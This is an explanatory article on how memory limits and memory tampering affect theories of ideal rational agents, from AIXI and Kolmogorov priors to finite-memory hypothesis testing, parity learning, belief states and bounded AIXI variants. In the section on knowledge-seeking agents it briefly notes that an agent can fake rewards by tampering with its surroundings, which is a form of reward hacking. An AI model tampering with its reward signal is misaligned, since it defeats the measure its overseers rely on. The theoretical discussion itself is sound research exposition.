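# Limited and alterable memory in theories of rational agents

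## What do theories of ideal agents assume about memory?

A theory of rational agents describes what a decision-maker with given aims and evidence ought to do. Most such theories assume that the agent still has a record of what it has seen, and address only which action that record supports. People and computers can seldom rely on such a record. Their memory is finite, so they fail to store some of what they see and later lose some of what they stored, and accidents, other people or other programs can change what remains. Work on limited and alterable memory studies what rational choice means under these conditions. It draws on decision theory, game theory, computer science and a mathematical theory of ideal agents in which the opposite assumption, a complete and true record, is unusually easy to see.

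The best-known agent in that theory is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and developed in a 2005 book. AIXI is a mathematical definition that nobody can run, but it serves as a standard. It describes the choices of an agent that starts with no particular knowledge of its world, considers every world that a computer program could generate, and narrows them down as evidence comes in. Agents of this kind are called universal agents, and they differ mainly in their goals.

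### The history and the policy

The agent and environment take turns. At step t, the agent sends an action, aₜ, and the environment returns an observation, oₜ. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, written a₁o₁a₂o₂ and so on. With two possible actions and two possible observations, storing the history takes two bits per step, so the memory required grows without limit as the interaction continues.

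An agent's memory state is the information it has when it chooses an action, and its policy is the rule for choosing an action from that state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each memory state, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions and the agent draws one, so two runs from the same memory state can produce different actions. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines an agent as a probability measure over actions "conditioned on the complete interaction history", so in its framework the memory state is the complete history. A deterministic agent is the special case in which one action always has probability 1. AIXI is deterministic, which does not reduce the value it can achieve, because the average value of several actions can never exceed the value of the best one.

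### Environments as programs

AIXI does not know which environment it faces. It treats each candidate as a computer program q that takes the actions so far as input and prints a sequence of observations. If these match the observations in the history, q is consistent with the history and remains a candidate. A single mismatch rules it out permanently. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains that AIXI learns through this elimination. Environments that involve chance need no separate treatment, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

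Eliminating the programs that contradict the agent's finite history still leaves infinitely many that disagree about what comes next, so the agent weights them using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K, because a short loop prints it. A string recording a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, the length of the string itself. Using a different universal computer changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two machines.

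The universal prior gives environment q the weight 2^(−K(q)), where K(q) is the length in bits of the shortest description of q. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simpler environments get more weight than complicated ones, but every computable environment gets a weight above zero.

### The value of an action

A universal agent takes the action with the highest value. Write h for the history before step t. The value of action a, as Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, define it, is then

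V(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) · [ γₜ · u(hao) + max V(hao, a′) ]

The sum runs over every observation o that might follow the action. The factor ρ(o | h, a) is the probability of that observation. It equals the share of the total weight of the programs consistent with h that belongs to those that print o after a. Inside the brackets, u(hao) is the utility, between 0 and 1, of the history extended by the new action and observation. The horizon function γₜ sets how much step t counts, and its values have a finite sum over all steps, so an endless future still has a finite value. The last term is the value of the best next action a′, which the agent calculates by applying the same equation to the longer history.

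The complete history determines which programs remain candidates, receives a utility from u, and is carried, one pair longer, into the next round of the calculation. Because of this last use, the agent's plan assumes both that it remembers its past now and that it will still remember the present later. For example, an agent that stops to read a signpost gains from doing so only if it still remembers what it read when it reaches the fork. Orseau and Ring call the history h "the memory of the agent".

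### Three steps and one bit to remember

A small example shows how much one entry can matter. Suppose only three environments are possible, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Real programs are far longer, but these lengths keep the fractions readable. The agent can go left or right. Its first two actions have no effect, and at step 3 the environment gives a reward of 1 for one direction and 0 for the other. Utility is the reward, and the three steps count equally.

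| Environment | Weight | Observation at step 1 | Observation at step 2 | Direction that pays at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | left |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | right |
| C | 1/8 | 1 | 0 | left |

Suppose B is the true environment. The agent goes left twice, and its history is "left, 1, left, 0". The 1 rules out A, leaving B with 2/3 of the remaining weight and C with 1/3. Going right therefore has a value of 2/3 and going left has a value of 1/3, so the agent goes right and collects the reward.

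If the first observation is now blanked out, the value function is strictly undefined, but the natural extension is to keep every environment that matches the observations still legible. All three environments match. Going left is rewarded in A and C, so its value is (1/2 + 1/8) divided by 7/8, which is 5/7. Going right has a value of only 2/7, so the agent goes left and gets no reward.

If the 1 is changed to a 0 instead, A is the only remaining possibility, and going left now has a value of exactly 1. The agent makes the same mistake as it did after the erasure, but this time it has no doubt. Losing an entry can also create false evidence. If the whole first pair disappears without leaving a gap, the record contains only "left, 0". The agent takes this for the complete history of a game that has only reached step 2, and concludes that it is in A.

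Before the game starts, an agent with an intact record can expect 6/7 of a reward on average, weighting the three environments as before. If the first observation is always blank, the average is 5/7. If something always inverts that observation and the agent doesn't know, the average falls to 1/7, far below what it would get with no record at all. An agent that knew about the inversion would read the entry backwards and average 6/7 again, so the harm here comes from the agent's assumption that nobody has altered the entry.

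The example also bears on an old dispute about the prior. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and they describe this as what people generally consider rational. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their effort to tie intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The disagreement may matter little in the end for an agent with a long and accurate record, but it matters a good deal for a forgetful one. In the example, the agent had lost its first observation, so it went left largely because A had started with half a unit of weight, and it had nothing left to correct that with.

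### What the agent wants

Three kinds of universal agent recur in this literature, differing only in their utility function u and sometimes their horizon function. Ring and Orseau (2011) compare all three in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward as part of each observation, and its utility is the newest reward. AIXI is this agent with the universal prior. The prediction-seeking agent has a utility of 1 whenever the newest observation is the one it considered most probable, and 0 otherwise. The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility −ρ(o₁…oₜ | a₁…aₜ), which is minus the total weight of the environments still consistent with the history, so it does well by ruling environments out. (This number is negative, although the general definition requires utilities between 0 and 1. Adding 1 repairs that and changes no choice.)

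The knowledge-seeking agent is the least familiar of these agents. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes it as needing no teacher and having the goal of exploring its world completely. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said part of its appeal is that an agent can fake rewards by tampering with its surroundings but cannot fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would plant there. He also acknowledged that the 2011 version suits only deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and, for example, watch television static forever.

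The reinforcement-learning agent's utility depends only on the latest observation, and the agent uses older entries only to make forecasts. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility, u, depends on the whole record. In the example above, after two steps with the history intact, the environments still consistent with it have a total weight of 3/8, so the utility is −3/8. Blanking the first observation makes environment A consistent with the record again and lowers the utility to −7/8, though nothing outside the record has changed.

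### Memory as part of intelligence

Legg and Hutter turn the same ingredients into a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments, of its expected total reward in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight, 2^(−K). They require that the total reward in an environment never exceed 1. AIXI has the highest possible score, as expected, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering built to reflect AIXI's equations.

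Legg and Hutter then compare some much simpler agents, whose scores depend on how much of the past they record. In one environment the agent can go up or down, and at step k it earns 2^(−k) if its action differs from the one before. The best strategy is to alternate. A learner that keeps statistics on single pairs of observation and action cannot find this strategy, because it never relates an action to the previous one, but a learner whose table covers the last two steps can. Legg and Hutter conclude that the longer table earns a higher score in general, and that extending it further back yields still more capable agents. They offer this as an intuitive ordering, not as a theorem about all agents. Still, it shows that remembering more is one way to be more intelligent on their measure. AIXI is the extreme case, because it keeps a record of everything.

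### Two assumptions and three failures

Hutter writes that AIXI "stores the entire interaction history and has perfect memory". This description combines two assumptions. The first is that memory is unlimited, so the record can grow at every step without anything being deleted. The second is that memory cannot be altered, so an entry stays the same once it is stored. Neither assumption implies the other, since a memory could be limited but unalterable, or unlimited but alterable.

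Without these assumptions, memory can fail in three ways. The agent may never store some information, because it lacks room or because its design has no place for it, as with the learner that could not discover alternation. It may store information and then lose it, because it overwrote the record to make space or because something damaged it. Or its memory may contain false entries. The agent can know in advance what it will never store, and plan around that. A loss may leave a visible gap, like the blank in the example, or it may not. A false entry leaves no gap, and the agent has a chance of noticing it only if it conflicts with something else the agent can check, such as how it would have acted.

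The second assumption, that the environment cannot alter the agent's memory, comes from the general picture behind AIXI, which places the agent and its memory outside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind and matter, because it acts on its environment from outside and nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. They mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is computing him.

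Researchers still treat the theory as a serious standard. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. They concede that AIXI is incomputable, that there is a significant gap between it and AI practice, and that it cannot regard itself as part of its own world because it falls outside the class of computable environments it considers. Hutter, Legg and Orseau co-wrote the paper, so the praise is not independent, but the concessions are probably more credible because they come from people with a stake in the theory.

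Within this tradition, Orseau and Ring were the first to press the point about memory. Their 2011 papers let the environment first read the agent's code and then rewrite it. In 2012, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* let the environment rewrite the agent's record of the past, and a companion paper, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, considered agents computed entirely by the environment. Orseau gave the everyday reason in the MIRI interview: people suffer amnesia, a robot might suffer it after a collision, and neither code nor memory is stored safely outside the world. For the study of memory, however, he and Ring kept everything else ideal. The environment cannot rewrite the agent's code, and the agents that check their own records for tampering have infinite computing power, so their mistakes cannot result from a lack of time to think.

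## How much can an agent learn with a finite memory?

Suppose an agent has a small memory that nothing can tamper with. It watches its world for as long as it likes without influencing it, and only has to work out what kind of world it is or what comes next. How well it does depends heavily on the task. A few bits of memory are enough to recognise a biased coin almost perfectly, but some noiseless patterns with short descriptions would take impractically long to learn.

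### Two coins and a handful of states

The standard model is a finite-state learner with m memory states. After each observation, it moves to a state that depends only on its current state and that observation. Its guess about the world depends only on the state it is in. The rules for moving and guessing never change. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well such a learner can decide between two hypotheses from unlimited observations.

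Let the learner watch one of two coins, each equally likely at the outset. One lands heads with probability p, which is greater than 1/2, and the other with probability 1 − p. Someone who tallied every flip would eventually be all but certain which coin it was. The finite-state learner's long-run probability of error cannot fall below

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(m−1))

For p = 0.6 this floor is 0.40 with two states, 0.165 with five and 0.025 with ten.

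A simple learner shows where the floor comes from. It moves up one state after heads and down one after tails, and stays put if there is no further state. In the long run it crosses from state 3 to state 4 as often as it crosses back. With the 0.6 coin, heads are 1.5 times as likely as tails, so the learner spends 1.5 times as long in state 4 as in state 3. With the 0.4 coin it spends 1.5 times as long in state 3. Being in state 4 instead of state 3 therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 coin by 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. Hellman and Cover call this factor γ and define it as the largest likelihood ratio divided by the smallest, where a likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. They proved that when any learner's states are sorted by the odds they imply, neighbours differ by at most a factor of γ, so the two extremes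 differ by at most γ^(m−1).

A learner with error e under either coin has odds of (1 − e)/e of being right, whichever way it guesses. The odds favoring one coin over the other therefore differ between its two guesses by a factor of ((1 − e)/e)², which cannot exceed γ^(m−1). Solving for e shows that the error is at least 1/(1 + γ^((m−1)/2)). *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) states the result in this form. For the two coins, √γ is p/(1 − p). More data cannot lower the error below this bound, because a misleading run of flips occasionally moves the learner from one end of its memory to the other, and it has kept no record that would show the run was a fluke.

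If one coin is more likely than the other at the start, the memory also has to be large enough for the evidence to outweigh the initial odds. Hellman and Cover's general formula applies only when γ^(m−1) is at least as large as those odds. Below that point, no state can hold enough evidence to reverse them, and the learner does best to ignore the tosses. For the 0.6 and 0.4 coins, γ is 2.25, so this happens to a two-state learner that starts with odds of 3 to 1. Under the universal prior, a hypothesis whose program is 100 bits longer than its rival's starts at odds of 2^100 to 1 against. Even then, if the two hypotheses correspond to the 0.6 and 0.4 coins, 87 states, which fit into seven bits, are enough for the evidence to count.

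An agent needs little memory for this problem because one more bit doubles the number of states, which roughly squares the error probability. It needs much more when the hypotheses nearly coincide. In a companion paper, *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, Cover and Hellman (1970) considered a choice between two coins with biases of 0.5 and 0.501, and calculated that no machine with 500 states picks the better coin more than about 73 percent of the time.

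What the learner stores also affects its error. The table gives the long-run error for the 0.6 and 0.4 coins for three learners: one that keeps an exact record of the latest flips and goes with the majority, one that uses the up-and-down counter described above, and one that comes as close as possible to the floor.

| Memory states | Latest flips | Plain counter | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
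| 4 | 0.400 | 0.308 | 0.229 |
| 8 | 0.352 | 0.165 | 0.055 |
| 16 | 0.352 | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A word-for-word record of the flips uses most of its space to store their order, which is irrelevant here. *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz) shows that the error of such a record shrinks only as a power of the number of states, whereas the error of a good summary shrinks exponentially. AIXI keeps its history in this same inefficient form, which is workable only because the theory places no penalty on storage.

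### Why the best learners use chance

The plain counter's error rate stays above the floor because the counter spends much of its time in the middle states, where the evidence is weak. Hellman and Cover fix this by making the end states hard to leave. A learner at either end that sees a contrary flip moves inward only with some small probability δ. It therefore spends nearly all its time at the two ends, where its guesses are most reliable. With ten states, the plain counter is wrong 11.6 percent of the time, while a small enough δ brings the error rate as close to 2.5 percent as desired.

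No learner is optimal, because for any δ above zero, a smaller one gives a lower long-run error. If δ were zero, the learner would stay forever in whichever end state it reached first, which could be the wrong one. The long-run error also leaves out speed. A learner with a small δ rarely leaves an end state, so it takes a long time to leave the wrong one.

Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, found no limit to how much memory a learner can save by randomising. However many states a deterministic learner has, there are problems on which it does barely better than guessing while a randomised learner with two states is almost always right. As an invented example, suppose a learner must tell apart two coins, one that lands heads once in a thousand flips and another that does so once in a million. A randomised two-state learner moves to state 2 after each head, and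 after each tail returns to state 1 with a probability of about 1 in 32,000. It is then in state 2 about 97 percent of the time with the first coin and about 3 percent of the time with the second. A deterministic learner with a handful of states cannot do this, because a run of tails drives it into a loop within as many flips as it has states. It therefore either forgets a head almost at once or remembers it until the next head.

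A year later, Hellman proved that for any given problem, a deterministic learner with a fixed number of additional bits beats the best randomised one, however large the memories are. This is compatible with the earlier result because the number of additional bits depends on the problem and has no upper limit across problems. Berg and colleagues later made this dependence more exact. They showed that if one coin's bias stays fixed below 1/2 while the other's approaches 1, each additional state helps the randomised learner more and more, but its benefit to the deterministic learner levels off. A learner could extract random bits from the coin flips themselves, but it would then have to store those bits. These results concern randomness in memory updates; whether an agent gains by choosing its actions at random is a separate question.

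The lower bound on error also assumes that the learner has no clock. If its rules can change with the number of steps elapsed, three memory states are enough to make the error arbitrarily small. Berg and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, call such results absurd when observations are unlimited, because the clock is a second, uncounted memory that grows without limit. A clock needs about log₂ n bits to count to n.

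*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2026) adds an adversary that can read the learner's memory but not write to it. The adversary sees every past observation and memory state, then sets the probabilities for the next observation within a permitted range. For example, it may choose any bias from 0.6 to 0.7 under one hypothesis and from 0.3 to 0.4 under the other. With one additional state, the learner can still hold the error down to the floor for the hardest fixed pair of distributions in the two ranges. In the example, the learner does not need the additional state, and the floor for ten states remains 0.025.

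### Biases as good use of a small memory

A person who learned like Hellman and Cover's learner would look irrational. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, applies this point to economics. In the model, a decision-maker who reasons by Bayes's rule has a fixed number of memory states and receives a series of signals. The series has a fixed chance of ending after each signal, and when it ends, the decision-maker must choose between two actions. Wilson finds that the best rule for using the memory produces "stickiness", salience, confirmation bias and belief polarization, which psychologists count as errors.

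The ten-state learner shows how such habits can arise. At an end state it disregards most contrary flips, which makes its opinion slow to change. Confirming flips never move it from that state, so it treats evidence for and against its view unequally, as someone with confirmation bias does. If it watched a many-sided die instead of a coin, it would change state only on the two most informative faces and ignore the rest, however much evidence they provided together, which resembles salience.

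Two learners' opinions can polarize even when both see the same, perfectly balanced evidence. One learner starts in state 9 and the other in state 2, and both see heads, tails, tails, heads. The first moves to 10 and most probably stays there. The second moves to 3, back to 2, then down to 1, where it most probably stays after the last head.

None of this shows that people have these habits because their memories are small. But it does weaken the case for inferring faulty reasoning from a biased response, since one has to know how much the reasoner could have stored. In a supplement to the 2014 paper, Wilson also proves that, under a stated condition, one more memory state strictly raises the expected payoff, so an agent with these habits still does worse than it could with a larger memory.

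### A simple pattern that needs a large memory

A well-designed summary can replace a long record in the coin example, but not in every problem. Parity learning is the standard counterexample. Someone picks a secret string x of n bits. At each step the learner sees a random n-bit string a and a bit b, which is 1 if a and x both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. With x = 101 and a = 110, both strings have a 1 only in the first position, so b is 1. There is no noise, and a program for this environment needs little more than the n bits of x.

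There are two obvious ways to find x. The learner can store the samples, each of which is a linear equation in the bits of x, and solve them together. According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), n + 1 samples are very likely to be enough, and storing them takes about (n + 1)² bits. Alternatively, the learner can store one candidate for x at a time, test it on fresh samples, and replace it with the next if it fails. This takes only slightly more than n bits of memory, but the number of samples grows exponentially with n.

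Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that a learner with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many samples to learn x. With fewer samples, its chance of naming x is exponentially small. For n = 1,000, storing x takes 1,000 bits and storing the full set of equations takes about a million, while n²/25 is 40,000. The theorem does not specify the rate of exponential growth, so it gives no definite number of samples for this n. Raz also notes that a more compact way of solving the equations needs about n²/4 bits, so the minimum memory for fast learning lies between n²/25 and about n²/4. More computing power does not help, because the proof allows any amount of calculation between samples. The proof also does not count the memory used to hold the current sample.

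The easier half of the proof deals with learners whose memory state is always a set of equations known to hold for x. To reach a particular state containing n/5 independent equations, such a learner must many times receive a sample that fits that state, and each time the probability of this is exponentially small. The probability of ever reaching the state is therefore about 2^(−cn²) for some positive constant c. If the memory is a small enough multiple of n² bits, there are so few such states that their combined probability is negligible, so the learner almost certainly never reaches n/5 equations. The harder half covers learners that store something other than equations. Raz shows how to imitate any such learner with one that stores equations. The imitation needs many more states, but few enough that the first half of the proof still applies.

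Letting the learner see the same data again does not remove the problem. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes a 2019 theorem by Garg, Raz and Tal about learners that go through the samples twice. If their memory grows more slowly than n^1.5 bits, the number of samples they need still grows exponentially in √n.

A universal agent with its complete history identifies a parity environment after about n samples, because its prior gives the environment a reasonable weight and every observation is exact. Parity is hard only when memory is limited, because the agent must hold many facts at once, and none of them reveals anything about x without the others. Raz uses this difficulty to build a cipher that stays secure against any eavesdropper with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory, as long as it is used fewer than exponentially many times.

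### The size of the predictor itself

An agent's memory also has to hold the agent's own program, which is subject to a different limit. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) gives a predictor unlimited time, storage and data, and requires only that it be computable. The predictor sees a sequence one bit at a time and guesses the next bit. Legg counts the sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

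For every such predictor there is a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the earlier bits. A program that generates the sequence needs only the predictor and a few instructions, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least n minus a constant. Guessing at random does not help, because the program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and choose the less likely bit each time.

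Legg shows that little more than n bits are also enough. The predictor runs every program of up to n bits in parallel and bases its predictions on one whose output matches the data. It must contain the number of these programs that print forever, because it uses that number to decide how long to wait for their output. No general method can calculate the number, and watching the sequence doesn't reveal it, so the designer would have to supply it.

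The argument applies to any bounded universal agent, but not to AIXI, which no program can compute. Whatever program a bounded agent runs, there is a world only slightly more complex than that program in which the agent predicts wrongly at every step, however much experience it has. Such an agent can be "universal" at most in the sense that it learns every world up to roughly its own complexity. Legg adds that the argument also holds for measures of complexity that count storage space, since reversing one bit takes almost no space.

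The theorem is about learning every sequence up to a given complexity, but some predictors can learn particular sequences far more complex than themselves. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however long and irregular its beginning. How often a bounded agent would meet a world it cannot learn to predict therefore depends on which worlds there are, which the theorem does not address.

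### When a short window is enough

*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) shows that a forecaster with a short memory can do almost as well on average as one that remembers everything, if the past and future of the process share little information. Their mutual information, I, is the number of bits that knowing one would save in describing the other. A forecaster that uses only the latest I/ε observations has an average excess loss of at most ε bits per step.

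To see why, take a process whose statistics stay the same over time, and consider the next L observations. The distant past can provide at most I bits of information about them together. When predicting each one, a forecaster who sees only the observations in between loses exactly the information that the distant past would have added. These L losses total at most I bits and shrink as the window grows, so a forecaster with a window of about L observations loses at most I/L bits.

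With the two coins, the only thing to learn from past flips is which coin it is, so I is at most one bit. A window of 100 flips then keeps the average loss below 0.01 bits. But a forecaster with no memory, who always gives heads a probability of 1/2, loses only 0.03 bits per flip compared with someone who knows the coin. This forecaster has learned nothing about which coin it is, so good forecasts are weak evidence of knowledge. In parity learning, I can be as large as n bits, and a window of n/ε samples with n + 1 bits each takes up roughly n²/ε bits. The encouraging theorem is therefore consistent with Raz's discouraging one on parity.

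A forecaster that consults only a short window may still need a large memory. Unless it knows the statistics of the process in advance, it has to learn what usually follows each possible window, and a complete table for windows of 100 coin flips would have 2^100 rows.

A forecaster with a low average loss can still fail at the predictions that matter to the agent. Imagine a world that shows a digit, produces a million steps of unrelated noise, asks for the digit, and then starts again with a new one. A forecaster with a short window gets nine out of ten of these answers wrong, yet its average loss is only a few millionths of a bit per step. The average counts every step equally, but the agent's utility may depend on giving the right answer when the question comes.

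## How well can an agent act on a summary of its past?

An agent needs to remember only what bears on its choices, which is often far less than it would need to predict everything it will see. It can also remember something by changing the world and looking at the change later.

### A sign at the start of a corridor

The usual setting for these questions is a partially observable decision problem. The world is in one of several hidden states. When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent then receives a reward and an observation, which is evidence about the new state but may be consistent with several states. In the basic version, the agent knows all the probabilities but not which state the world is in.

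Suppose the agent walks down a corridor of L squares. A sign in the first square points left or right with equal probability. The squares after it look alike, and the agent can only walk forward until it reaches a junction in the last square. Turning the way the sign pointed earns a reward of 1, and turning the other way earns nothing. The hidden state is the agent's position and the direction of the sign.

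| What the agent has to go on | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Current observation only | 1/2 |
| A window of fewer than L observations | 1/2 |
| A window of L observations | 1 |
| One stored bit | 1 |
| Current observation only, with chalk marks on the floor | 1 |

A window of recent observations doesn't help the agent here unless it reaches back to the sign. With L = 1,000, an agent that remembers only the latest 999 observations does no better than one with no memory, while an agent that stores one well-chosen bit does as well as one that remembers its complete history.

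An agent without internal memory can use chalk to record which way a sign pointed. Whenever it sees a sign pointing left or is standing on a marked square, it marks the square ahead before stepping onto it. At the junction, it turns left if the floor has a mark and right otherwise. Each action depends only on what the agent sees at that moment, so the floor holds the bit. The agent has to copy the bit from square to square, and one lost mark erases it. If each mark has a 1 percent chance of rubbing off before the agent reaches it, an agent that sees a left sign turns left after a corridor of 100 squares only 37 percent of the time, and the average reward falls to about 0.68.

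### Belief states and finite-state controllers

There is a general recipe for a summary that loses nothing. The belief state, b, assigns each hidden state its probability given the history. After action a and observation o, the agent computes a new belief for each state s′:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each new state, based on the old belief and the action. Multiplying by P(o | s′) gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. It can then discard the old belief, the action and the observation. The future depends on the past only through the present hidden state, so if two histories lead to the same belief, any plan has the same expected reward after both. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, lists the belief state among the summaries that are "Markov",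 which means that the probabilities of the next summary depend only on the current one and the action.

Storing a belief state can still take more than any fixed amount of memory. Suppose the sign is blurred, the agent may read it several times before setting off, and each reading is independently correct 80 percent of the time. Every "left" reading multiplies the odds in favour of left by 4, and every "right" reading divides them by 4. The belief therefore depends only on the number of "left" readings minus the number of "right" ones. If the agent can read the sign as often as it likes, this difference has no upper limit.

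A finite-state controller has a fixed amount of memory, which can reduce the reward it earns. It is the finite-state learner from the coin problem, except that its memory state determines an action instead of a guess. In the clear corridor, a two-state controller is perfect. With the blurred sign and three readings, a controller that overwrites its bit at each reading earns 0.8 on average, while an agent that acts on its belief state follows the majority of the readings and earns 0.896.

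A universal agent's belief state would have to include the weight and current internal state of each of infinitely many programs. The raw history is a finite description of this belief state, because the history and the prior together determine every weight and internal state. A full record of the past wastes space when an agent only has to tell two coins apart, but for AIXI it is more compact than the belief state.

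### When can two histories share a memory state?

Hutter asks how coarse a summary can be if the agent is willing to lose a little reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ below 1, so no history is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). Let Q*(h, a) be the highest expected discounted reward an agent can get after history h if it takes action a next and still has its full history to go on. The condition is that, for any two histories h and g that share a memory state,

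|Q*(h, a) − Q*(g, a)| ≤ ε for every action a.

If this holds, some policy that depends only on the memory state has a value within 2ε/(1 − γ)² of the best achievable value for every history.

The proof treats the memory states as the states of a small Markov world, whose transition probabilities are averages over the histories that share a state. Solving this world gives an estimate of every Q* value. If the estimates for the next step are wrong by at most δ, those for the current step are wrong by at most γδ + ε, because discounting multiplies the next step's error by γ and merging histories adds at most ε. The largest error is therefore at most ε/(1 − γ). An agent that acts on these estimates loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) with each choice, so its total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

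Earlier results on merging states mostly required the merged process to be at least approximately Markov, but Hutter's result does not. In one of his examples, an agent in the first situation gets a small reward immediately, followed by an even chance of a good or a bad position. In the second situation, it gets no immediate reward but is sure to reach the good position next. The two situations have the same value despite their different futures, so they can share a memory state.

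An agent can choose the wrong action even when the histories it merges have the same best action. Hutter gives a counterexample with two states and an agent that cares only about its next reward. In the poor state, action α gives a reward of 1/6 and β gives nothing. In the rich state, α gives 1 and β gives 1/2. α is therefore better in both states, but it always leads to the poor state, while β leads to either state with equal probability. An agent that can't tell the states apart and compares long-run average rewards finds that α earns 1/6 and β earns 1/4, so it chooses β. The general condition excludes this merger because the values in the two states are far apart. Hutter left open how much an agent can lose when merged histories agree on the best action but only approximately on its value.

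Under this condition, an agent with k actions that rounds the Q* values and merges all histories whose rounded values agree needs at most (3/(ε′(1 − γ)³))ᵏ memory states to stay within ε′ of the best value. This limit does not otherwise depend on the environment. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 0.5 out of a possible 10, the limit is 36 million states, so 26 bits are enough to record which state the agent is in.

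The corridor shows why an agent may need more memory than these 26 bits. Halfway down it, the expected reward for each action is the same whether the sign pointed left or right, because an agent with its full history can still turn correctly at the end. The condition therefore lets the two histories share a memory state there and separate again at the junction. A finite-state controller that merged them halfway could never separate them, but Hutter's agent can, because it recomputes its memory state from the complete history at every step. His theorem limits how many distinctions a policy has to draw at any moment, not how much an agent must store to draw them later. In parity learning, the limit on states does not grow with the length n of the secret string, but learning the string quickly takes memory on the order of n² bits.

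Hutter himself also objects that the merging rule uses Q*, and that anyone who knew Q* would already know the best action. He thinks the result is valuable for learning. No complete history ever repeats, so even an agent with unlimited storage must group histories before it can learn from frequencies. The theorem shows that an agent searching a rich enough collection of groupings need not reject one merely because the resulting process isn't Markov.

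### Bounded versions of AIXI

Several computable agents are based on AIXI, and they mostly limit computation. Hutter's own version, AIXItl, limits each program's length to l bits and its computing time to t per step. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent considers all programs within the length limit, about 2^l of them, as candidate policies. Each program proposes an action and estimates its future reward. The agent considers only programs that provably never overestimate this reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter's earlier paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives the agent's total computing time as 2^l · t per step, which is about 10^30 times the time limit of a single program when l is 100.

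Neither limit applies to the stored past. Every program receives the whole history as input and can also reuse notes that it wrote on its work tape in earlier steps. The time limit does restrict how much of the history a program can read at each step, since it can read at most t symbols in t operations. Eventually a program leaves most of the history unread at each step, and the distant past can influence an action only through the notes. But the notes can grow by up to t symbols at every step, with no limit on their total length.

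In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2019) removes the limit on program length as well. The candidate environments are programs in a language where every program terminates, and the agent calculates values to as many digits as it needs to compare two actions. An exact tie would make the comparison run forever, so Katayama randomises the last digits of the prior, which makes the choice computable with probability 1. The value function still takes the complete history as input.

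A practical agent must also limit what it stores. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented MC-AIXI-CTW, the first version of AIXI that a computer could feasibly run. It plans by sampling possible futures, and it replaces the class of all programs with prediction trees of limited depth. The agent writes its history as a string of bits. For each context of up to *D* preceding bits, including the empty context, it counts how often a 0 and how often a 1 came next. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it gives the next bit a probability of (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1) of being 1, so three ones and no zeros yield 0.875. It then averages the forecasts of all trees of depth up to *D*, with more weight on smaller trees. A shortcut called context tree weighting does this in time proportional to *D*, even though the number of trees is enormous.

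The agent thus keeps the latest D bits exactly, where D is the context depth, and uses only the counts from everything older. According to *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), the number of tree nodes that hold counts grows at most linearly with time. This number cannot exceed the size of a full tree, on the order of 2^D, so for a fixed depth, memory eventually grows only because the counts need more digits.

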